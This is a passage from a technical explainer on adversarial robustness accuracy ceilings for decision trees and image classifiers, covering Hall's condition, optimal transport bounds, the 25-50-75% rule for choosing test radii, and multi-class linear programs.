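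The argument requires the values to stay within the scaled range. If a tester computes the minimum and maximum from the training data, some test values can fall below 0 or above 1, and the boxes around those examples may not contain the centre point. A few such outliers can keep the ceiling slightly above the majority share at ε = 0.5, but that radius is still hardly sensible.

### The same radius on two datasets

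Vos and Verwer computed ceiling curves for eight tabular datasets and used two of them to show how much the effect of a radius of 0.1 can vary. On cylinder-bands, which has 277 samples and 37 features, this radius has no effect on the ceiling. On blood-transfusion, they report that no classifier can do better at this radius than always predicting the majority class.

The number of features partly explains this. Two samples conflict at ε = 0.1 only if they differ by at most 0.2 in every feature, which is less likely when there are more features. Cylinder-bands has 37 features. Blood-transfusion has four, but effectively only three, because the volume of blood duplicates the information in the number of donations. Its donors also average five or six donations on a scale that runs to 50, so most of them fall within a small part of the scaled range. The way a table's categories are encoded can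 also increase the distance between rows.

The raw rows show that the blood-transfusion result is very nearly right, with five exceptions. All five are people who gave blood in March 2007 and had already given it 50, 46, 43, 41 and 34 times. At ε = 0.1, two donors conflict only if their donation counts differ by at most 9.8, their last donations by at most 14.8 months and their first donations by at most 19.2 months. Only one non-returning donor, who had given 44 times, conflicts with any of the five. Another had given 38 times, but had last done so 23 months earlier, which is too far from the five donors' last donations. The remaining non-returning donors had given 24 times or fewer, which is too few to conflict with any of the five.

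For these five donors, |W| is 5 and |N(W)| is 1, so Hall's condition fails and the ceiling is at least four samples above the majority share. A simple classifier achieves this gain by predicting "will donate" for anyone with more than 29 donations who last gave less than 14 months ago, and "will not donate" for everyone else. The attacker can change the number of donations by up to 4.9 and the time since the last one by up to 7.4 months, which isn't enough to move any of the five across either threshold. Under attack, the classifier gets 574 of the 748 donors right (76.7%), compared with 570 (76.2%) for always predicting "will not donate".

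Hall's condition can't hold on this table until ε is nearly twice as large. The donors with 50, 46, 43 and 41 donations need four different partners. Only two non-returning donors have given more than 24 times, so at least two of the four must pair with someone who has given 24 times or fewer. One of those two has at least 43 donations and so differs from their partner by at least 19, or 19/49 of the feature's range. The majority-optimal range therefore can't start before ε = 19/98, or about 0.194.

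A difference of half a percentage point is too small to see on a plot of the curve, and a rule that depends on five unusually loyal donors is unlikely to help much on new data. Vos and Verwer's practical advice about ε = 0.1 still holds. But the exact radius at which predicting the majority class becomes optimal can depend on a few isolated rows, and a tester who treated every radius below 0.194 as informative would be badly misled.

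### The approach to the majority share in a smooth population

The ceiling can stay just above the majority share even when there are no isolated rows to remove, as happens in an idealised population where each class follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) works out the best robust accuracy for such populations when the classes are unequal in size.

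In this example, a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The majority class has mean −1 and makes up 0.76 of the population, about the same share as in the blood-donor data. The minority class has mean +1. The radius ε is now measured in standard deviations. The 0.5 rule doesn't apply, because a normal distribution has no smallest or largest value.

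Suppose a classifier predicts the minority class above a threshold t and the majority class below it. The attacker pushes majority samples up by ε and minority samples down by ε. A majority sample survives if it started below t − ε, and a minority sample survives if it started above t + ε. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=0.76\,\Phi(1-\varepsilon+t)+0.24\,\Phi(1-\varepsilon-t).$$

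This is the ordinary accuracy of the same threshold on two classes with means ±(1 − ε). The attack has the same effect as moving the class means closer together. For ε below 1, setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best threshold,

$$t^*=\frac{\ln(0.76/0.24)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{0.576}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

No other kind of classifier can do better, because the attacker can shift every majority sample up by exactly ε and every minority sample down by exactly ε without knowing the classifier. This leaves an ordinary classification problem with means ±(1 − ε), for which the threshold t* is optimal. At ε = 1 the shifted classes coincide, so the feature carries no information about the class and always predicting the majority class is optimal.

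| ε | Best threshold | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with the threshold kept at 0.58 | Best robust accuracy if the classes were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.841 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.773 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.691 |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 0.761 | 0.694 | 0.599 |
| 1 | none | 0.760 | 0.613 | 0.500 |

This curve has no flat stretch at the start, because the two bell curves overlap everywhere and any positive radius lowers the best possible accuracy. Always predicting the majority class is strictly optimal only from ε = 1, but the curve has almost reached 0.76 long before that. With no attacker, the best classifier is 11.6 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the majority class. This advantage falls to 2.4 points at ε = 0.5 and to less than a tenth of a point at ε = 0.75, where the best possible classifier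 would be expected to get only seven or eight more samples right on a test set of 10,000.

Class imbalance causes this slow approach. If the classes were equal in size, the best threshold would be 0 at every radius and the best accuracy would be Φ(1 − ε), which at ε = 0.75 is still almost ten points above its floor of 0.5. With unequal classes, the best classifier predicts the minority class only for values that favor it strongly enough to outweigh the larger class's higher prior probability. As the attacker brings the means together, those values become more and more extreme. At ε = 0.75, the best classifier predicts the minority class only above 2.31, although the average minority sample is at 1, and it classifies just 2% of the minority class correctly under attack.

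Pydi and Jog's general result explains why the advantage doesn't vanish sooner. They prove that for any two-class population with majority share s, the best robust accuracy is

$$s+\sup_A\bigl[(1-s)\,p_1(A)-s\,p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\bigr],$$

where p₁(A) is the proportion of the minority class in a region A, and p₀(A^{2ε}) is the proportion of the majority class within 2ε of that region. (The supremum, sup, is the largest value, or the limit if no region attains it.) This is the deficiency formula with proportions in place of counts, and the majority class is optimal exactly when no region offers a profitable trade. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) also extends earlier results for equal classes to unequal ones. In the normal population, a profitable region exists at every ε below 1. Far enough to the right, minority samples outnumber majority samples even after the attacker's shift, because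 the ratio between them grows without limit. But hardly any samples lie that far out. At ε = 0.9 the best threshold is 5.8, and the advantage over the constant answer is less than one in a billion.

The fourth column of the table gives the robust accuracy of a classifier designed without an attacker in mind. At ε = 0.75 this accuracy is 0.694, well below the majority share. It first falls below that share just above ε = 0.52, where a better classifier could still beat it by about two points. A trained model can therefore do worse than always predicting the majority class at a radius where that constant prediction isn't optimal. Dobriban and colleagues show that this conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the class imbalance, and that with equal classes the same threshold is best for both.

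Additional features change the result only if they help separate the classes. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the formula still holds for the L-infinity norm when the class means differ in just one feature and all the others are noise. When the class means differ in several features, the best linear classifier behaves as if each feature's mean had moved towards zero by ε, and it gives no weight to any feature whose mean is within ε of zero. Once ε reaches the largest of these means in absolute value, the attacker can make the two classes coincide.

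The accuracy ceiling does not fall all the way to the majority share at any radius useful for choosing a test, either in this population or in the blood-donor table. In both, how far the ceiling is above the majority share is a better guide than whether the two are equal.

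## Choosing radii from the curve on eight tabular datasets

Vos and Verwer choose test radii separately for each dataset, at points on the ceiling curve where the attacker matters but always predicting the majority class is not yet optimal. Their 2022 paper uses this rule to compare nine ways of training decision trees on eight tabular datasets. On four of the eight, the published scores at the chosen radii still give almost no evidence about which method is better.

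### How earlier studies set the attacker's strength

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, a fast method for training robust trees, and tests it with ε = 0.1 on all 14 datasets. A two-page summary with the same title (Vos and Verwer, 2021) gives the radius as 10% of the feature range and uses 13 datasets.

The two papers probably used different attackers. In the 2020 paper, GROOT scores 0.943 under attack on the banknote data at ε = 0.1. In the 2022 paper, where every feature runs from 0 to 1, it scores 0.684 at ε = 0.09 and 0.640 at ε = 0.11. With the same scaling, the 2020 score should fall between those two, so the 2020 experiments most likely applied the 0.1 to unscaled features.

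For the blood donors, a radius of 0.1 can fall at either end of the ceiling curve, depending on whether the data are scaled. In raw units, 0.1 is a tenth of a donation, which can't move anyone across a threshold halfway between two whole numbers. The ordinary tree in the 2020 paper accordingly scores 0.769 under attack, the same as GROOT. On the scaled data, 0.1 is almost five donations, and the ceiling that Vos and Verwer plot has fallen to the majority share.

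In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) listed the changes an attacker could make to each of three datasets, instead of setting a radius. Each change uses a fixed amount of the attacker's budget. On the wine data, the attacker can raise the alcohol level by half a percentage point if it is below 11%, which uses 20 units, or lower the free sulfur dioxide by 2 g/L if it is above 25 g/L, which uses 50. Two more rules cover sugar and acidity, and the total budget ranges from 20 to 120.

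Vos and Verwer call the attackers in both papers arbitrary. That is a little harsh for TREANT, the training method proposed by Calzavara and colleagues, who chose which features to attack after studying each one's importance and distribution of values. At the largest budgets, their forests of robust trees still had robust accuracies of 0.728 on wine, where 63% of the samples are in the larger class, and 0.809 on credit-card data, where 78% are. Robust accuracies above the majority share prove that always predicting the larger class wasn't optimal on those test sets. But the experimenters could learn this only after training the models, and the scores don't show how much higher robust accuracy could have been.

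In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues varied the radius by dataset, but only for training. They used 0.3 for breast cancer, 0.2 for diabetes and ionosphere (radar signals), and 0.05 for several larger datasets. To measure robustness, they attacked each correctly classified sample until its label flipped and averaged the sizes of the perturbations. This avoids choosing a test radius, but it doesn't give a robust accuracy to compare with a ceiling.

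### The 25-50-75% rule

Vos and Verwer start from the range between the top of the ceiling curve and the majority share. They pick the radii at which the ceiling has fallen 25%, 50% and 75% of the way down. If c₀ is the ceiling with no attacker and s is the majority share, the three target ceilings are

$$c_0-q\,(c_0-s),\qquad q=0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75 .$$

At q = 1 the target is the majority share itself.

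The ten-sample example has c₀ = 1 and s = 0.6, so the targets are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The ceiling first reaches them at ε = 0.025, 0.03 and 0.05.

The rule does not always determine a single radius. In the example, the ceiling is 0.7 from 0.05 to just under 0.175, so any radius in that interval meets the 75% target. A model's score can still change within the interval. The classifier that answers B above 0.85 and A below gets six of the ten samples right at ε = 0.10 but five at ε = 0.16, because at the larger radius the attacker can push the sample at 1.00 across the threshold. Flat stretches are usually shorter in larger datasets, but in tables of whole numbers a single large drop in the ceiling can pass several targets at once.

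This happened with the blood donors. According to the code's notes on PyPI's *ROCT* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), Vos and Verwer changed the last of that dataset's three radii to avoid a duplicate. The rule presumably produced 0.02 twice, and they replaced the second with 0.03. In the original units, a radius of 0.01 means two donors can conflict only if they have given blood the same number of times. At 0.02 their donation counts may differ by one, and at 0.03 by two.

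The table lists the radii for all eight datasets, from the smallest to the largest.

| Dataset | Samples | Features | Majority share | ε at 25% | ε at 50% | ε at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 748 | 4 | 0.762 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 306 | 3 | 0.735 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 11 | 0.633 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.651 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
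| Banknote authentication | 1,372 | 4 | 0.555 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 0.641 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Cylinder bands (printing faults) | 277 | 37 | 0.643 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 0.650 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

No single radius would have suited all eight datasets. A radius of 0.1 is beyond the 75% point on the first four and short of the 25% point on the last three, so it falls between the two points only on the banknotes dataset. Even the best single radius would fall between them on only three of the eight.

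Chen and colleagues trained with radii of 0.3 for breast cancer and 0.2 for ionosphere, which fall within the ranges that the rule later produced. Their radius of 0.2 for diabetes, however, is more than twice the 75% radius. The single tree they trained at that radius had a clean accuracy of 0.688, compared with 0.747 for an ordinary tree and 0.651 for the constant answer, so it lost most of the accuracy that an ordinary tree gains from the features.

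An attacker with ε = 0.45 on the breast-cancer dataset seems absurdly strong, but the radii reflect how coarse the features are. All nine are whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so two samples always differ by a multiple of 1/9 in each scaled feature, and the ceiling can change only at multiples of 1/18. The chosen radii lie just above 5/18, 7/18 and 8/18. At the largest, the attacker can shift every score by four points, and two patients with opposite diagnoses conflict unless some score differs by the full nine points. Enough of these patients differ that much to keep the ceiling above the majority share. The curve does not show whether anyone could tamper with a medical record to that extent.

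### The training methods

ROCT, short for robust optimal classification trees, is the method that Vos and Verwer propose in the 2022 paper. For a given depth, it searches for the tree with the highest possible robust accuracy on the training data. Because only the leaves that a sample's box overlaps matter, the training problem, which normally alternates between attacking and improving the model, becomes a single minimisation:

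1. Each decision node gets variables for the feature it tests and the threshold b it uses.
2. For each sample and node, two yes-or-no variables record where the attacker can send the sample. It can go left if x − ε ≤ b and right if x + ε > b, where x is its value in the tested feature. Both can be true.
3. A sample can reach a leaf if it can take the required turn at every node on the way there. It counts as an error if any leaf it can reach has the wrong label.
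4. A solver chooses the features, thresholds and leaf labels that minimise the number of errors.

Vos and Verwer test six variants. Some use a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. Others use maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), where the goal is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. The "warm" variants start from a tree found by GROOT.

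GROOT is greedy, meaning it chooses one split at a time and never revises it. Ordinary greedy methods often score a split by its Gini impurity, which for a group with class proportions p and 1 − p is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. GROOT instead scores a split by the worst impurity the attacker can cause. Suppose a threshold puts six A samples on the left and six B samples on the right, so the ordinary impurity is 0. If two samples of each class lie within ε of the threshold, the attacker can swap them, leaving each side with four samples of one class and two of the other. The impurity rises to 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 0.44, hardly better than the 0.5 without a split. GROOT would choose a threshold with fewer samples near it, even one that separates the clean data a little less well.

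GROOT computes this worst case directly with a formula, which helps make it about a hundred times faster than TREANT. TREANT is also greedy, but it runs a numerical optimiser for every split and adds constraints so that later splits don't make stronger attacks possible. Neither method finds a useful tree for the XOR pattern, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, because no single split helps. ROCT finds the correct tree because it optimises all the splits together.

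The ninth method is an ordinary decision tree from the scikit-learn library, trained with no attacker in mind.

### The design and the average scores

For each dataset, Vos and Verwer trained on 80% of the samples and tested on the other 20%. They chose the maximum depth by three-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on two thirds of the training data and scores on the remaining third. They limited each fit to 30 minutes. Most ROCT variants can return the best tree found when time runs out. GROOT, TREANT and one of the MaxSAT variants can't, so Vos and Verwer replaced any unfinished run with a constant prediction.

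The paper says the robust score checks each box for *samples* with a different label. That would give every method the same score at a given radius, so the intended check must be for *leaves* with a different label, which is the exact check for a single tree.

| Method | Mean robust accuracy | Best or tied for best (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.388 | 0 |
| TREANT | 0.692 | 7 |
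| GROOT | 0.726 | 16 |
| ROCT, MaxSAT (LSU solver) | 0.729 | 13 |
| ROCT, MILP started from GROOT | 0.735 | 17 |

The other four ROCT variants average between 0.714 and 0.726. Vos and Verwer conclude that ROCT improves on the state of the art and that GROOT was already close to optimal.

The paper doesn't compare these averages with the majority share, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. The majority share averages 0.659 across the eight datasets, 27 percentage points above the ordinary tree. On cylinder bands, the ordinary tree scores 0.000 at all three radii because the attacker can push every test sample into a leaf with the wrong label. TREANT beats the majority share by about three points, and the best ROCT variant beats it by less than eight. If the radii hit their targets exactly and the curves start at 100%, the target ceilings average about 0.83, so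 even the best method gets less than halfway from the majority share to the ceiling.

The nine methods have 101 first places in total across 24 comparisons, so on average more than four methods tied for first.

### Where the comparison was informative

Vos and Verwer list scores for GROOT and three ROCT variants: MILP, MILP started from GROOT, and MaxSAT with the LSU solver. This table gives the lowest and highest of those four scores at each radius, or a single number if all four are equal.

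| Dataset | Majority share | At the 25% radius | At the 50% radius | At the 75% radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.555 | 0.742–0.822 | 0.669–0.724 | 0.625–0.644 |
| Wine | 0.633 | 0.638–0.680 | 0.633–0.662 | 0.633–0.659 |
| Cylinder bands | 0.643 | 0.714–0.732 | 0.643–0.750 | 0.643–0.679 |
| Ionosphere | 0.641 | 0.817–0.845 | 0.817–0.845 | 0.775 |
| Breast cancer | 0.650 | 0.869 | 0.818 | 0.774 |
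| Blood transfusion | 0.762 | 0.720–0.760 | 0.727–0.767 | 0.760–0.767 |
| Haberman | 0.735 | 0.726–0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Diabetes | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.649 |

On diabetes, all four methods score 0.649 at all three radii. That is 100 of the 154 test samples, which is what always predicting the majority class should get. On Haberman, 11 of the 12 scores are 0.742, or 46 of 62 patients, and always predicting the majority class should again get about 46. The remaining score is one patient lower.

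The blood-transfusion scores vary more, but the differences mostly show how far each method falls below always predicting "will not donate". That constant prediction should be correct for about 114 of the 150 donors, and the best method is correct for 115 (0.767).

On the breast cancer dataset, the four methods tie at every radius, but they score 12 to 22 points above the majority share, so they have all learned something useful. They may well have found the same small tree. The problem is therefore learnable at these radii, but the tie gives no reason to prefer one method.

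That leaves four datasets on which the methods differ while beating the constant answer, and two of those have very small test sets. Cylinder bands has 56 test samples, so each sample accounts for 1.8 points, and the largest gap in its row is six samples. The gaps on ionosphere are two samples out of 71. Only the banknote and wine comparisons use more than 200 test samples.

A ceiling strictly between its top value and the majority share is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an informative comparison. Vos and Verwer do not draw this conclusion, which is a reading of the published table. The rule reliably excludes radii at which no method could do well, but the methods under test may still do poorly at the radii that remain.

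### Why trees can fail below a high ceiling

If the diabetes curve starts at 100%, the rule's target ceilings were about 0.91, 0.83 and 0.74, yet every listed method scored 0.649. The ceiling applies even to a classifier of any shape fitted to the labels of the samples it is scored on. A trained tree has only a few thresholds and is not trained on the test samples, and either limitation could explain the gap.

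A later thesis, *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025), helps to separate them. It introduces a faster exact search called RobTree and runs it on the same datasets and radii, with the depth fixed at two. RobTree finished within 30 minutes in every case, while the MILP variant started from GROOT timed out in 21 of 24. Because RobTree's search finished, its results are the best robust accuracies that any depth-two tree can reach on the training data. On diabetes these are 0.686, 0.668 and 0.661 at the three radii. Even when fitted to the same labels it is scored on, a tree this small gains at most three and a half points over the majority-class share, so at depth two most of the gap comes from the limits of the tree itself.

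The thesis also shows that the methods did not have to tie on diabetes. At ε = 0.05, the depth-two trees score between 0.714 and 0.747 on test data, well above 0.649. The depth selection in the 2022 experiment may have led all the methods to trees that act like the constant answer.

But the wider spread in the thesis isn't much more informative, because a radius that spreads out the scores does not necessarily reveal differences between algorithms. At the thesis's radius, the MILP and MaxSAT variants and RobTree all reach the optimal training score of 0.686, but their test scores are 0.747, 0.721 and 0.714. The highest and lowest differ by five test samples, and that difference depends on which of several optimal trees each solver happened to return. At ε = 0.07, GROOT has the lowest training score, 0.625, and the highest test score, 0.682.

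On other datasets, small trees come much closer to the ceiling. Vos and Verwer trained trees for two hours each and compared them with the ceiling on the training data, which removes the problem of unseen samples. In some cases, optimal trees of depth one or two matched the ceiling. GROOT's trees mostly scored within 5% of the optimal ones, and only one scored below 92% of the optimum, at about 87%. This supports the claim that greedy training does well in practice, but mainly for shallow trees, because the solver could prove optimality on most datasets only up to depth two.

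In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2023) give a ceiling that accounts for the tree's structure. They keep a trained tree's splits and look for the leaf labels that give the highest robust accuracy. Two samples of different classes now conflict if the attacker can move both into the same leaf, even if their boxes do not meet. These conflicts form a larger graph, and the size of its maximum matching is the fewest errors that any labelling of the leaves can achieve.

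This ceiling is never higher than the general one, because two boxes that meet share a point, which lies in some leaf. In the ten-sample example at ε = 0.027, the general ceiling is 0.9. A tree with a single split at 0.85 sends all six A samples and the B samples at 0.36 and 0.60 to the left leaf. Each of these B samples conflicts with all six A samples, so the matching has two edges and the tree's own ceiling is 0.8. A tester can compare the two ceilings to see how much accuracy is already lost to the choice of splits, before considering labels or new data.

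### Scores above the targets

Three test scores in the 2022 paper are higher than the ceilings the rule targeted, assuming the curves start at 100%. On ionosphere, the best score at ε = 0.28 is 0.845 against a target of 0.82, and all four listed methods score 0.775 at ε = 0.36 against a target of 0.73. On breast cancer, all four score 0.774 at ε = 0.45 against a target of 0.74.

This is not in itself a contradiction, because a ceiling computed on one set of samples doesn't limit scores on another. Vos and Verwer don't state whether they computed the ceilings on all the samples, the training set or the test set.

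The choice of samples can't be the full explanation, though. Under attack, Demirören's ionosphere tree at ε = 0.36 gets 208 of 280 training samples and 55 of 71 test samples right, or 263 of 351 (74.9%) in total. If both studies scaled the features the same way, the ceiling for the whole table at this radius is at least 74.9%, above the 73.1% target. The tree also exceeds the target on the training and test parts separately. On breast cancer at ε = 0.45, the same calculation gives a ceiling of at least 75.5%, against a target of 73.8%.

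Both radii therefore lie at most about 70% of the way down the curve, not 75%. For breast cancer, this is because the curve has too few steps for the ceiling to match every target. The miss is harmless for comparing algorithms, but a study using this rule should report the ceiling it obtained at each radius, and on which samples, because the label "75%" may be several points off.

### Later use of the rule

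Demirören repeats the rule and adopts all 24 combinations of dataset and radius, so the running times are directly comparable with those of ROCT. Demirören acknowledges that the thesis does not examine whether the radii suit its purpose and that any bias in the earlier choices would carry over.

Vos and Verwer themselves did not follow the rule in their relabelling experiments, which use one radius for each of ten datasets, from 0.005 to 0.1. Five of those datasets also appear in the 2022 study. Only the wine radius, 0.025, falls between the earlier 25% and 75% points. The others are well below the 25% point: 0.01 for diabetes, 0.05 for banknotes and ionosphere, and 0.1 for breast cancer. At 0.1, two breast-cancer patients conflict only if they are within one point of each other on all nine scores. The paper does not explain its choice of radii. Smaller radii may be more realistic, and they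 leave more room for a method to beat the constant answer.

Vos's 2025 dissertation reprints the rule, the radii and the scores unchanged, and adds that realistic applications such as fraud or malware detection may involve attackers whose possible perturbations do not form a box. The matching argument still works for such attackers, because it depends only on whether two samples can be moved to a common point. But a single radius may no longer describe the attacker's strength, in which case the tester would first have to decide which limits to vary along the curve's horizontal axis.

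## Ceilings for many classes, and their values on image data

All eight tables that Vos and Verwer used have two classes, but the standard image benchmarks have ten or more. With more than two classes, the size of a maximum matching no longer gives the accuracy ceiling, and a tester has to solve a larger optimisation problem to compute it. That problem is easiest to understand by first restating the two-class ceiling in terms of optimal transport.

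### Moving one class onto the other

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Suppose each class has k samples. A transport plan pairs every sample of class A with a different sample of class B and moves the first onto the second. A move has cost 0 if the two samples conflict, meaning they are at most 2ε apart, and cost 1 otherwise. Let C(ε) be the minimum average cost per move over all plans.

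This cost limits the robust accuracy of every classifier. A classifier gets at most one sample right for each free move and at most two for each move that costs 1, so the number of correct answers among the 2k samples is at most k + k·C(ε). König's theorem guarantees that some classifier reaches this number, so

$$\text{ceiling}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1+C(\varepsilon)}{2}.$$

For a finite sample, the formula reduces to the familiar ceiling, 1 − M/n. This is because the moves that add nothing to C(ε) in the optimal plan form a maximum matching, so C(ε) = 1 − M/k.

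The transport form also covers whole populations, where the plan moves probability instead of individual samples. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the formula is still exact in this case, under mild technical conditions. The attacker's regions need not be boxes or balls, because the transport cost depends only on whether two regions meet. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a shorter proof and added a population version of Hall's condition. For two equally common classes, no classifier can do better than a coin toss if and only if some plan moves one class onto the other without moving anything further than 2ε.

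The factor of 2 is easy to omit. Dohmatob treats a move as free only up to a distance of ε instead of 2ε. The resulting limit on accuracy is valid but too high, because it is the exact ceiling for an attacker with half the radius. None of the ten samples conflict under this threshold at ε = 0.04, so the limit is a perfect score, although the true ceiling is 0.8. Pydi and Jog use the right threshold in their theorem but omit the factor of 2 in an example. There, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other is entirely at 0, and ε is 0.75. They give a lowest possible error of 3/8, but their theorem gives 1/2, because every sample of the first class is within 1.5 of the second.

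All three papers weight the two classes equally. When the classes differ in size, their formula therefore gives a ceiling on the average of the two classes' accuracies, and this ceiling is never below 50%. For the blood donor data, it would not be comparable with a plain accuracy of 76.2%.

### Two-class ceilings on three image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the two-class ceiling for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

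Under the L-infinity norm, the lowest possible error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is almost always zero below a radius of 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to 50%, as it must for two equally common classes with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error rises above zero only after a radius of 0.2, or 51 grey levels. At the time, defences had shown robustness on CIFAR-10 only up to about 0.1, where perfect accuracy is still possible.

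The 25-50-75% rule is of little use when the curve is this close to a single step. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs, all three radii would be at or very near 0.5, where always giving the same answer is already optimal or nearly so.

Bhagoji and colleagues therefore focused on the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An L2 radius is not comparable with an L-infinity radius of the same size. With an L2 radius of 3.8, an attacker can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by about 0.14 each, or turn 14 pixels from black to white.

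In this norm the ceilings fall gradually, and the comparison with trained networks becomes informative. Bhagoji and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains networks on images altered by an attack, and then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. Without an attacker, the same kinds of network reach 99.9% on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs and 97% on cats and horses. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 1.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about seven grey levels.

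The classes in CIFAR-10 are the furthest apart, and it takes a much larger L2 radius to bring the ceiling down to 50% there than on the other two datasets. Yet training failed earliest on CIFAR-10, so the distance between classes is a poor guide to how hard they are to learn.

### Why matching fails with three classes

If three samples from three different classes all conflict with one another, a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can get at most one of them right. But a maximum matching contains only one pair, because the third sample has no partner left, so the formula 1 − M/n gives a ceiling of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

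The formula still gives a valid upper limit, but the limit can be too high because König's theorem applies only to bipartite graphs. In a triangle, for example, covering every edge takes two vertices, but the largest matching has one edge.

The best deterministic classifier correctly classifies the largest set of samples in which no two conflict. In general graphs, finding such a set is NP-hard, and even approximating it well is intractable. A tester with ten classes and tens of thousands of images needs a different approach.

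### A linear program for any number of classes

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, avoid the hard problem by allowing randomised classifiers, which assign each input a probability for every class and then draw an answer from those probabilities. The attacker knows the probabilities but has to choose the altered input before the draw.

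For each sample v, let q_v be the lowest probability of the correct answer anywhere in its allowed region. Let p_v be the sample's weight, normally 1/n. The ceiling is then the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\text{ceiling}=\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in S} q_v\le 1 \ \text{ for every } S\in\mathcal{S}.$$

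Here 𝒮 contains every set of samples from different classes whose allowed regions all share a point. A single sample counts as such a set, so no q_v can exceed 1.

Every classifier must satisfy these constraints. Its probabilities add up to 1 at the point that the regions in S share. Each q_v is at most the probability of v's class at that point, and the classes are all different, so the q_v add up to at most 1.

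Conversely, some classifier achieves any values that satisfy the constraints. At each input, this classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest q_v among that class's samples whose regions contain the input. The samples with these largest values, one per class, all have regions containing the input, so they form one of the sets in 𝒮, and the probabilities add up to at most 1. The classifier can give any remaining probability to any class.

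With two classes, the constraints involve only pairs, and some optimal solution sets every q_v to 0 or 1. Randomising therefore doesn't raise the ceiling, and the program returns 1 − M/n.

Every linear program has a dual, which here is a minimisation with the same optimal value. It describes the attacker's problem. The attacker gives each set in 𝒮 a non-negative weight and minimises the sum of the weights, subject to the sets containing any sample v having a total weight of at least p_v. In practice, this means moving samples of many classes onto as few shared points as possible. If some optimal weighting gives the sets containing v a total weight greater than p_v, every optimal classifier has q_v = 0 and gains no accuracy from that sample.

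The dual is also a transport problem. It moves one class onto the other when there are two classes, and moves all the classes towards common points when there are ten.

### Three samples, with and without a common point

Randomising helps with the three conflicting samples, u, v and w, when each pair of their regions overlaps but no point lies in all three. The only constraints are then q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Setting each q to 1/2 satisfies them, so with equal weights the ceiling is 50%, compared with 33% for a deterministic classifier. Where two regions overlap, the optimal classifier chooses between their two classes with equal probability.

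If one sample has more than half the weight, always predicting its class is more accurate. In general, the ceiling is max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2).

Now suppose that the three regions do share a point. The added constraint q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 lowers the ceiling to max(p_u, p_v, p_w), which is 33% with equal weights. Randomising no longer helps. (Dai and colleagues print both expressions as values of the lowest possible loss, but they are accuracies.)

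Both cases can occur for the same samples at different radii. Suppose three samples form a triangle with sides of length 1. Under the L2 norm, the allowed regions are balls, and each pair of balls intersects once ε reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once ε reaches about 0.577. Between those radii, a classifier that uses a coin toss is more accurate than any deterministic one.

Dai and colleagues found the same effect with artificial data. They drew 1,000 points for each of three classes from round clusters centred 3 units from the origin and about 5.2 units from each other. Dividing the plane into three sectors was optimal up to a perturbation radius of about 2.5 for tight clusters and 2.3 for looser ones. Beyond that, randomised answers did better than both the sectors and a constant answer. Balls around the centres first touch in pairs at a radius of about 2.6, and all three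 share a point at 3.

### Boxes that meet in pairs share a point

Under the L-infinity norm, three or more boxes always have a common point if every two of them intersect. In each feature j, every box covers an interval. Let a_j be the largest left end among these intervals and b_j the smallest right end. The intervals with these two ends intersect, so a_j ≤ b_j. Every interval starts at or before a_j and ends at or after b_j, so every interval contains a_j. The point with coordinates a_1, a_2 and so on therefore lies in all the boxes.

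Any set of mutually conflicting samples from different classes then gives a constraint, and a tester can find all the constraints from the conflict graph. Under the L2 norm, each candidate set needs a separate geometric check. Dai and colleagues compute the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the samples and compare it with ε.

Randomising can still help with boxes, however. Take these five samples with two features and ε = 0.25:

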